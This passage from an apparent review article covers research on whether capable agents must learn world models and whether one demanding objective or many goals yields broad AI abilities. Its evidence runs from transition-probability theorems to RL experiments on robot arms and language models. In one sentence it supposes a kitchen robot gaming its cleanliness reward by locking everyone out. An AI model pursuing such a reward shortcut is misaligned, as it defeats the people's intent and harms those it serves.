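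Theorem 1 is that any such policy, for $n>1$, fully determines an estimate of every transition probability. If the true probability is $p$ and the estimate is $\hat{p}$, then

$$|\hat{p}-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The result assumes only that the agent reaches this level of success. It doesn't assume that the agent is rational or has a particular architecture or training.

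### How a choice gives away a probability

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it picks. Suppose a robot stands at a sprung door that opens on 30% of pushes and then shuts again. To find out whether the robot's behaviour reflects this number, an observer gives it a goal with two alternatives. The robot can raise its left arm and then open the door at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or raise its right arm and then open the door more than $k$ times in ten pushes.

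The robot cannot influence how many pushes succeed. It can only pick the more likely alternative, and the arm it raises shows its choice.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left arm |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left arm |

As the observer raises $k$, a perfect robot switches arms at $k=3$. Three openings out of ten pushes gives the correct estimate of 0.3. The observer never looks inside the robot's network and doesn't need to watch the door.

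An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point. With a failure rate of 0.4, it is allowed to pick the left arm at $k=2$, because a 38% chance is just over 60% of a 62% chance, and the estimate would then be 0.2. More pushes reduce this error but require deeper goals. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome, and raising an arm adds one to the total, so $N$ pushes need a depth of $2N+1$. The proof repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

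### How accurate the model has to be

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound at depth 51 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{50\times1}}=0.1.$$

At depth 5,001, the error bound is 0.01. Making the bound ten times as tight takes goals about a hundred times as deep, and an agent pursuing a goal of depth 5,001 would have to attempt the same transition 2,500 times. The true error can shrink faster than the bound. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, it scales as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

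Even agents that usually fail must know a lot about how their world works. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 501. For any failure rate below 1, the bound on the error approaches zero as the goals get deeper.

Rare events are an exception. If a transition happens once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the transition's probability. A perfect agent would then make the same choices as if the event never happened. An agent could therefore be excellent at goals of moderate depth and know nothing about unlikely accidents.

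### A million goals that require no model

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out why. It concerns myopic agents, which care only about the state they reach after their first action. In an environment with 20 states, such an agent could aim for any of more than a million sets of states. Even if it chose perfectly for every set, nobody could use its choices to put a limit on any transition probability.

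A myopic agent only needs to pick the action most likely to succeed, whether its chance of success is 51% or 99%. Any pattern of choices would be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, whatever those effects are. The agent's choices therefore can't rule out any value for any probability.

Here too, goal diversity matters more than the number of goals. Either-or goals that span many steps make the agent compare probabilities of different sizes, and each comparison narrows the range of possible values. One-step goals don't have this effect, however many there are.

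### Recovering a model from flawed agents

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, using ten agents for each amount. An algorithm then gave each agent a series of either-or goals, simpler than those in the proof, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

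The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and level of experience. A failure rate of 1 makes the theorem's bound meaningless, but the algorithm still recovered the probabilities fairly well. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Quadrupling the depth that agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4% roughly halved the error, as the theorem would suggest if the agents had met its conditions.

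Setting deeper goals for the same agents helped much less. For the least experienced agents, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. These agents had inaccurate models of the environment, and the algorithm could recover only the models their choices were based on.

A more important limit of the experiment is that every agent was model-based, meaning it learned an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. The algorithm had no access to that model, so its success is good evidence that outsiders can recover a model from behaviour alone. But the researchers already knew that each agent had a model, and they did not test whether a model-free agent acquires one by practising many goals.

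### From a world model to untargeted abilities

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain why agents gain abilities that training didn't target. To do well on a variety of training tasks, an agent has to learn an implicit world model, which could then support tasks it never trained on. The proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals, not at every composite goal. An agent that has learned certain sets of simple tasks may therefore know enough to generalise, in principle, to any task. Richens and colleagues also note that world models can support reasoning about uncertainty and other minds, so simple navigation might have been enough to produce abilities that some theories of evolution attribute to complex social life.

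The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds, and training on many goals might never produce one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, which can be extremely hard when the environment is complicated. The theorem also concerns the goals an agent can achieve, regardless of what it trained on. If training on one demanding objective produced the same competence, the agent would need the same world model.

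An agent can also contain information that it can't use. Suppose an agent has memorised the right answer to every either-or goal in the proof and can do nothing else. An observer could work out all the transition probabilities from its answers, and a planning program could use those probabilities to pursue any other goal. But the agent itself couldn't pursue a goal that wasn't on its list. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Limited network capacity might favour more general knowledge, much as Hubinger and colleagues argued it could favour search, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

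Even an agent that uses its model well may struggle if its world changes. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that agents that adapt to a wide range of changed environments must learn what causes what. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a machine has two dials that always move together because one drives the other. An agent can predict both dials, and so achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing which one drives the other, but it needs to know this if someone disconnects them. So even in theory, a wide range of goals in one world doesn't prepare an agent for every other world.

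### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

The original proof covers only deterministic agents that see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions.

An agent can always achieve at least half the best possible success rate on an either-or goal by tossing a coin between the two alternatives, and its choices then reveal nothing about how its world works. The extended proof therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Its guarantee is also weaker. For a perfect agent and a transition probability of 0.5, the error at depth 51 is at most about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for deterministic agents.

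The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Because the either-or goals have no deadline, the agent can wander at random after its first action and will eventually make all the required attempts, though it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result would also fail if the goals were about what the agent sees, because an agent to which everything looks the same could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

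This makes the original theorem less surprising too. Each either-or goal tests whether the agent knows one transition probability, and only the first action is difficult. An agent that chooses correctly on all of these goals must know the probabilities. Developers' goals rarely isolate a single probability, so competence at a broad set of ordinary goals could leave much of the agent's knowledge of the world untested.

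The goals in the first proof are also enormous. At depth 51, an either-or goal written out in full lists every order of successes and failures over 25 attempts, for a total of about 34 million sequences. Cifuentes showed that goals of width 2, which have only two sequences, are enough. These resemble the simpler goals that Richens and colleagues used in their experiment.

Suppose the robot can meet its goal either by opening the sprung door with one push or by failing to open it several times in a row. If the chance of opening is 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343, so the robot should aim for the failures. Four in a row have a probability of 0.240, so it should aim for the single success instead. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the chance of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster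 than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the original bound. This version strengthens the case for training on many goals, because the agent needs competence at far fewer and simpler goals than the original version required.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav take another approach to partly hidden environments. They assume that episodes restart, so an observer can recreate the same history and query the agent again. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of what it will observe. Approximate restarts add only a small error.

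Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed a different condition, the requirement to do well at every goal. Nayebi instead used average regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance on average across a range of tasks. This is closer to real training, which usually rewards average performance. Nayebi treated predictions as bets between two outcomes. An agent with low average regret can't make many bad bets where much is at stake, so it must be able to distinguish the outcomes in those cases. Nayebi also proved that some mixtures of tasks force an agent to track which regime it is in, using internal variables that the paper compares to basic functions of emotion.

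### Knowledge in pieces

An agent can do well on average across many goals and still not know parts of how its world works. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a large class of agents must do poorly on some goals. They consider any agent that is less than optimal and chooses its action deterministically from the current state and the goal, without using its history. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent does worse than that rate allows on some goal, possibly a very deep one.

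If an agent is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete each stage of a task, it is less than 1% as likely as that policy to complete 500 stages in a row. The theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees an almost perfect model only if an agent keeps its failure rate below some fixed level as goals get deeper. An agent whose errors compound in this way can't do that.

Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They give it goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and certify its knowledge of the transition if it does well enough. For low failure rates, this gives a tighter guarantee than the original theorem. In one test at depth 100, it limited the error to about 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the original bound. But someone must already know the transition's true probability, or have a good estimate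 of it, so the check can't be used to discover how an unfamiliar world works.

They also tried the method in a maze with 625 cells, using an agent that planned routes with an incomplete model. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took a near-optimal route to the key and then the door. When they placed a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed the check, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The two tasks had a similar structure but differed in whether the agent's model was accurate at the critical steps. An agent like this can succeed at goals nobody planned for, but only if they don't depend on transitions its model gets wrong.

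### What an agent has to remember

An agent may also have to work out which of several environments it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must do well in every environment without being told which one they are in. They prove that if two environments look the same at some crucial point but require different actions there, a near-optimal agent's memory at that point must differ between the two.

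The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the end of the upper or the lower arm, but not whether it is in the version of the environment where the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent that always committed to one arm at random would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because training pulled it towards opposite actions at the fork and it often failed to commit to either arm. An agent that saw its last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and agents with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached 75–78%. A recurrent agent that was told the version also reached only 78%, so much of the recurrent agents' shortfall may come from difficulty in training their networks rather than from missing information.

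Yamin and colleagues then tried to read the version from each agent's internal state. On the agent's first visit to the fork, they did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor indicates which version it is. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and come back, they were right 97–100% of the time.

The agents had to remember this difference because it affected what they should do. If two environments differ but call for the same actions, the theorem doesn't require memory to distinguish them. A second theorem shows that memory contains enough to reconstruct the effects of each action, but it applies only when the memory can predict success at special goals that test individual steps. As with the either-or goals, an agent has to know the details of its world only where some goal depends on them.

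### New goals built from familiar parts

If a world model supports any goal in principle, systems trained explicitly as world models should handle new goals in a familiar environment. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *AnyGoal* (October 2026). They trained models to predict the effects of actions from recordings of experts performing four tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting a peg and handling a cube. They then used the models to plan for eight new tasks in the same environments. A planning program tried sequences of actions in the model, carried out the best one and planned again.

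In one new task, Avoid-T, the agent has to steer around the block that the experts always pushed. Nam and colleagues checked that the individual positions and actions in the new tasks were familiar from training. Only the combinations were rare, such as being far from the block while moving away from it.

The models often failed. To test whether poor vision was the cause, the researchers also trained three models that received the exact positions of everything instead of images. These models could still plan well on new tasks that involved moving through empty space, sometimes better than on the original task. On tasks where the agent had to handle objects, their planning got worse, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Planning a path through empty space can tolerate mistakes because many paths lead to the same place, but pushing an object in the right direction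 leaves less room for error.

In the two-room environment, models that worked from images predicted more accurately on the new task than on the old one, but they planned worse. Their internal descriptions of the scene may have distorted the differences between positions that were needed for planning. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful for a new goal.

A further test suggests one reason for the failures. Nam and colleagues kept the state the same, changed the action they gave the model, and measured how much its prediction changed. The prediction changed less in situations where the experts nearly always did the same thing. When experts far from the block always move towards it, a model can predict the next state quite well while ignoring the action. Such a model has partly learned to predict the experts' behaviour instead of the effects of actions.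 The weaker response fits the pattern of failures, though it doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns agents that are already competent at many goals. The models learned from experts pursuing a narrow set of goals, and advocates of broad training would expect them to pick up habits specific to those goals. But Nam and colleagues did not train any models on a wider range of goals, so their experiments don't show whether that would have helped.

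They argue that training can't realistically cover every combination of state and action, and doesn't need to. If each part of the next state depends on only a few things, a model can predict the result of a new combination if its training included those few things together. For instance, when an arm pushes a block, the result may depend on where the arm touches the block and which way it pushes, but not on where the block is on the table. A model that had learned this could predict the result of a push anywhere on the table. Training goals would then have to cover the different kinds of contact, but not every position of the block.

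## The view that one demanding objective is enough

An agent might gain many abilities from one training goal instead of a long list, provided the goal is hard enough and the world is complicated enough. To eat, a squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them, even though nobody sets it each of these tasks separately.

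Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, use this example to argue that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. They claim that abilities would arise because they help an agent maximise a reward that doesn't specify them. This is stronger than the trivial claim that a designer could produce an ability by rewarding it directly, for instance by giving an agent a point for every grammatical sentence. Their second example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It would have to spot dirty utensils among the clutter, pick them up, remember where they belong, follow conversation well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade children to make less mess.

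On this view, the variety in an agent's abilities comes from the world rather than from its goals. Silver and colleagues expect that a robot would develop much the same abilities whether it was rewarded for healthy meals or for satisfied users. They also see an advantage over training each ability separately, because abilities that develop together for one purpose are already integrated.

The main evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero discovered new openings, learned to balance influence against territory, and played safe when ahead. The same method worked for chess and shogi.

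The argument claims that an agent needs many abilities to do well in a rich world, and that it can acquire them by trial and error. Silver and colleagues call the second claim a conjecture. The theorem of Richens and colleagues leaves a similar gap between needing an ability and acquiring it. Even the first claim holds only if there is no easier way to score well. A kitchen robot that scored well by locking everyone out would need neither language nor social skill. Designing a world without such shortcuts might take as much work as writing a list of goals.

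Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply, objects to reducing everything to one number. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps a separate score for each objective, such as cleanliness and safety. *Reward is not enough* (2022) allows that the original paper may have been a deliberate provocation to start a broader discussion.

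### Opponents that keep changing the problem

An early experiment is closer to the squirrel's situation than Go is. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them. Neither team earned reward for using the boxes and ramps around them.

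The hide-and-seek agents developed several abilities that their training did not target. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place before the search started. Later the seekers found a way to ride on top of a box and drop into the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

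The objective stayed the same throughout, but each time one team improved, the other faced a harder task, and the layout also varied between games. Silver and colleagues count other agents as part of the environment, so for them this is what a rich world should provide. Someone who favours many goals could equally say that the opponents supplied a stream of new tasks.

### A robot arm with one goal

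In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) tested a single goal without opponents or reward. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses recorded trajectories to learn what states tend to follow each action. In three tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin, or push a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to navigate a spiral maze. The agent received one example of the finished state and tried to reach it in every episode.

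Liu and colleagues ran a random policy for 75 million steps on each arm task and 40 million in the maze, and it never solved any of these tasks.

| Task | Successes with random actions | Attempts before the first success with one goal (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 attempts | 3,197 |
| Block into bin | 0 in 600,000 attempts | 9,329 |
| Peg into hole | 0 in 600,000 attempts | 15,895 |
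| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 attempts | 11,724 |

The arm learned skills well before it first succeeded. It learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to lift it. Some of its behavior, such as punching the lid until it flipped over, had no obvious use. Separate training runs also produced different solutions. In the bin task, one agent slid the block against the wall and flicked it across, another lifted it and put it down gently, and a third chose between these methods depending on where the block started.

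Liu and colleagues compared these agents with others that pursued a range of goals, from easy to hard, designed by people to lead up to the target. The single-goal agents had considerably higher success rates on all four tasks. They also did better in three of four tests where the researchers moved the object by up to five centimetres along each axis. This contradicts the advice of Andrychowicz and colleagues to train on many goals even if only one matters. The result surprised Liu and colleagues, because an agent that has never reached a goal should have no sensible estimate of how to get there.

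A demanding objective was not enough by itself, even on these tasks, because the result depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues gave the same single goals to several other methods, including one with hindsight relabelling and one that received a detailed reward for partial progress, and these almost never succeeded. A method that generates its own intermediate goals succeeded only in the maze.

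### Goals to pursue and goals to learn about

The agent in these experiments was told to pursue only one goal, but it learned about many because, after each episode, the algorithm trained the policy to reach a wide range of states from the agent's own experience.

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on many goals mattered by training the policy on the hard goal alone. They reasoned that this narrower training should help if the agents succeeded only by specialising in one task, but it made performance worse. Narrower training helped slightly when the agents pursued a range of goals while collecting experience, but not enough to explain the advantage of pursuing a single goal. They conclude that treating the problem as many tasks is crucial to good performance, although only one task counts in the end.

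The paper's title is therefore true of what a person has to supply, but not of what the policy trains on. The result partly supports both sides of the wider dispute, because the agent did better when it pursued one hard goal instead of many easier ones, and also when it learned about many goals instead of one. Nobody had to write down the extra goals, because they came from the agent's failures.

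However, those extra goals are limited to places the agent reaches on the way to its target. An arm will learn to grasp if it has to lift a lid, but it might not if it could do its job by pushing. Liu and colleagues also measured success only at the target, so we don't know how well their policies would have done on other goals.

### Why a distant goal can drive exploration

A later study explained much of the effect. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, looked at the network's embeddings of states and goals. If each action's embedding matches the average embedding of the states that follow it, then the policy is in effect maximising

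$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\Big],$$

where $\psi(s_t)$ describes the state at step $t$ and $\psi(g)$ describes the goal. The product of the two is large when a state resembles the goal, as far as the network can tell. Resemblance to the goal therefore acts as a reward, even though the environment gives none.

Before training, the network gives nearly all states similar embeddings, so they all resemble the goal. Training then has to make visited states distinguishable, and whatever their embeddings have in common doesn't help with that. Each embedding has length 1, so a large shared part leaves little room for differences. Suppose every visited state has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal. That shared part adds $0.9^2=0.81$ to the score of every pair of states, and the rest of the embedding can change the score by at most ±0.19, so all scores lie between 0.62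 and 1. Without the shared part, they could range from −1 to 1. Training therefore shrinks the shared part, and the visited states stop resembling the goal.

The agent then heads for places it hasn't searched, because they still look promising. Once it finds the goal, training makes the states along the successful route resemble the goal more, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

Bastankhah and colleagues confirmed this by changing the embeddings directly. When they made a patch of a maze look like the goal, the agent kept making detours to it, even in episodes when it also reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided it and found another way round. The effect also appeared without a neural network, in a version that stored 16 numbers for each state in a table. When the researchers stored each similarity separately, without embeddings, the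 agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

Having a goal also kept the search focused. In one test, a room in the maze had an extra reading that changed at random at every step. An agent rewarded for novelty visited 91% of the possible states, most of which differed only in that reading, while the agent with a single goal visited 36%. Without the random reading, both covered most of the maze.

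This helps to explain why pursuing many goals did worse. In another maze, Bastankhah and colleagues compared an agent that always pursued the same goal with one that pursued a new random goal in each episode. The second agent kept visiting areas unlike the target, so the places it had already searched kept their resemblance to the target. It often got stuck in small areas that still looked slightly promising. But these goals were random numbers and the target was unreachable, so the comparison is weaker evidence about sensible goals chosen by a person. The explanation is also about search, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to learn things that its search never requires.

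### One mathematics problem

Language models seemed to provide a more striking case. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, repeatedly on a single problem. The reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

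The problem was about a circle and a line, but training on it also improved the model's scores outside geometry. In one run on this problem, the model's algebra score rose from 37.1% to 89.5% and its number theory score from 24.2% to 83.9%. Its score on a set of easy questions outside mathematics rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 problems lowered that score to 42.2%. The model was solving the training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its average test score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the end, its solutions to the training problem mixed correct steps with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test questions were still readable.

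Training on one problem can still give a model a lot of practice. The model made 1,024 attempts per step, or more than a million by step 1,000, and an extra term in the training objective encouraged it to vary them. With another problem, Wang and colleagues found that progress mostly stopped after about 150 steps when this term was left out. The model's own attempts seem to have provided some of the variety that a larger set of problems would have.

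That other problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it. It usually set up the right formula and reached the final step, taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. More than half of its answers were correct to one decimal place. The official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, but training on it still raised the MATH500 score to 72.8%.

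### What the model knew beforehand

A natural reply is that a single problem can't teach a model algebra, number theory and geometry, so the model must have known them already. Predicting text from many fields had in effect given it many tasks before reinforcement learning began. Wang and colleagues agree, and write that the ability was "already buried in the base model". Several of their experiments support this:

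- They rewarded the model only for putting its final answer in the required box, whether or not the answer was right. Its MATH500 score rose to about 65%.
- They removed the reward altogether and kept only the term that encourages varied output. After 20 steps the score was 63.4%.
- They put the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt of a larger version of the model, without any training. Its score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

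The untrained small model boxed its answer only 60% of the time, and up to about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Roughly four fifths of the gain from the sail problem could therefore come from presenting answers better. The other 7 points or so seem to require a reward for correct mathematics. They also seem to require a problem with several steps, since training on the cube root alone did no better on MATH500 than rewarding the format.

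Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less from training on the sail problem, which raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2%, so one problem again worked about as well as many. The size of the gain depended far more on the model than on the number of problems.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended the result to other subjects. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several disciplines and required more skills worked better than any natural problem or larger datasets. This is consistent with distinguishing the diversity of goals from their number, because one problem can contain a lot of variety.

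The robot-arm agents had no pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain their skills. But those skills were much narrower, all involving one object and one target. AlphaZero also learned from scratch, but it learned only to play board games. None of these cases shows that one objective produces broad competence in a system without broad earlier training.

### A computer as the rich world

If a rich world is what matters, a computer is an obvious candidate, since people use computers for almost every kind of intellectual work. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) put language models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where the models could run commands, edit files and use the internet.

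Strong models often benefited from the sandbox without any training. GPT-5's score on a mathematics competition rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on following precise instructions rose from 59.3% to 72.0%. In one chemistry task, a model installed the software it needed to convert compound names into molecular structures. The sandbox didn't always help. GPT-5's biomedicine score fell from 55.8% to 49.0%. Where the sandbox did help, it must have drawn on abilities the models already had.

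Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that before training did worse on most tests with the sandbox than without it. The model had to answer questions about documents stored as files, sometimes hidden among irrelevant ones. The documents ranged from encyclopedia articles to fiction and news. The team trained other copies of the model in the sandbox on only mathematics or only software engineering.

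| Test (score in %) | Untrained, no sandbox | Untrained, sandbox | Trained on varied documents | Trained on mathematics | Trained on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.0 | 32.5 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 36.5 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 25.6 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 21.2 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 49.3 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 47.8 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 10.5 | 17.6 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
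| Following instructions | 33.7 | 29.0 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Software engineering | n/a | 11.2 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 17.4 |

*All the trained models used the sandbox in these tests.*

Training on documents improved every score, although none of the training tasks came from these tests. Much of the improvement came from learning to use the sandbox properly. In mathematics, the trained model scored 20.8 points higher than the untrained model did in the sandbox, but only 7.3 points higher than the untrained model did without it. The average number of turns per task fell from 23.7 to 7.0, as the model stopped taking aimless turns. Some of what it learned carried over to ordinary text, where its mathematics score rose from 46.0% to 51.0%.

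Training inside the sandbox also mattered. When the model trained on the same document tasks without a sandbox, it later scored only 33.1% in mathematics when tested inside one. But results were mixed for Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model that already used the sandbox well. After sandbox training, it improved by 12.2 points on long documents but only 1.2 in mathematics, and it got slightly worse at biomedicine and following instructions.

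The document training doesn't test whether one objective is enough, because it combined many kinds of task in one environment. Training on mathematics alone is a closer test, and it transferred almost as well to most of the other subjects. But training on software engineering lowered four of the six scores outside software, even though software engineering involves constant work with files and programs. The environment and the starting model were the same in both cases, so the choice of tasks made a large difference.

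## The view that models gain mainly what they were trained on

People who think models gain mainly what they were trained on expect training to bring large gains at the trained task and small ones at tasks close to it. They would expect the result of one of the sandbox experiments, in which a model trained only on software engineering got worse at most other subjects. If a model suddenly becomes much better at something it wasn't known to be trained on, they suspect it had relevant training that outsiders don't know about.

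*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence. The researchers trained a small language model on 14 million examples from several subjects, then made six copies. They used reinforcement learning to train five of the copies in one domain each and the sixth in all five domains together. The table shows how many points each copy gained on five tests.

| Test | Trained on maths | Trained on coding | Trained on science | Trained on following instructions | Trained on using tools | Trained on all five |
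|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | +19.1 | +3.9 | +5.1 | +9.2 | +3.3 | +22.1 |
| Coding | +2.6 | +6.9 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Science questions | +15.8 | +3.9 | +11.1 | +6.9 | +3.4 | +10.9 |
| Following instructions | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +21.1 | +2.4 | +22.8 |
| Using tools | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +9.1 | +10.7 |

Models hardly improved at following instructions or using tools unless they were trained on those skills. Science was an exception, since maths training improved performance on science questions more than science training did. The researchers suggest that these questions depend more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge, so subject labels are a poor guide to which tasks are similar.

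The last column is harder to explain on the narrow view. The copy trained on everything beat the tool specialist at using tools, although it had on average half as many training steps per domain. Training in other domains alone did not improve tool use, but it seems to have helped when combined with tool training.

Gains can also shrink with distance from the target. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to build small interactive web applications. Its pass rate on the main test rose from 26.9% to 41.3%, and its score on a related test of web applications rose by 4.5 points. On five tests of other skills, including code editing and competition maths, it gained 0.3 to 2.2 points. Jin and colleagues take these gains as a sign of transferable skill. The smallest could be noise, but the results show that narrow training need not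 damage other abilities.

The large gain also depended on feedback designed for this one task. When the model earned a reward only for applications that met every requirement, its pass rate rose only slightly, to 27.0%. It did much better when it earned partial credit and the training concentrated on the parts of the code that had caused each failure. Even then, its pass rate on one of the six categories of application fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

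### What mathematics training does for other subjects

Developers often train models on mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other domains. They measured this with a transferability index,

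$$\mathrm{TI}=\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics tests}}\times100.$$

If a model's mathematics scores double and its other scores rise by 20%, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell.

The training method mattered more than the size or type of model. To check this, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another through supervised fine-tuning, imitating solutions written by a stronger model. Both improved greatly at mathematics. The reinforcement learning copy also rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding test and stayed at about 70% on following instructions, while the fine-tuned copy fell to 21.9% and 42.3%, respectively.

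Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations and word choice less than imitation did. This may be because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it to write like another model. So some failures of transfer may come from damage done by the training method rather than from having nothing useful to transfer.

However, most of the successful transfer came from one planning test, where the score of the copy trained by reinforcement rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. That copy's index on other kinds of reasoning was 79.6, but it would be about 15 without the planning test. The imitating copies improved just as much on this test, so the starting model may simply have been bad at giving answers in a usable form.

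### Subjects that need their own practice

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in more directions in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems that software can grade. It covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and simulation, where the model must work out what code does without running it. They trained models on 3,000 problems from one of these six domains at a time, then on all 18,000 together.

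Mathematics, code and science improved even when the model was trained on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved much only when it was trained on them directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any domain could bring that knowledge out. Difficulty may also be part of the explanation, since scores on hard mathematics and code tests rose less with training on other domains, and some of the logic and simulation tests were among the hardest.

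They then trained larger-scale models on the full collection and compared them with models that others had trained on mathematics or science. On a type of logic puzzle in its training set, the smaller Guru model scored 39.4%, while three narrower models of the same size scored 1% or less. But on two tests outside the six domains, it did no better than the best of the narrower models. The larger Guru model was clearly ahead on one of these tests and level on the other. Training on six domains therefore helped mostly with those six.

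Harder training in one domain also weakened performance in another. When the team replaced a mix of mathematics problems with mostly difficult ones, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a fairly easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. The more demanding objective made the model more specialised, which is the opposite of what people who think one such objective is enough would hope for.

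### When tasks pull against each other

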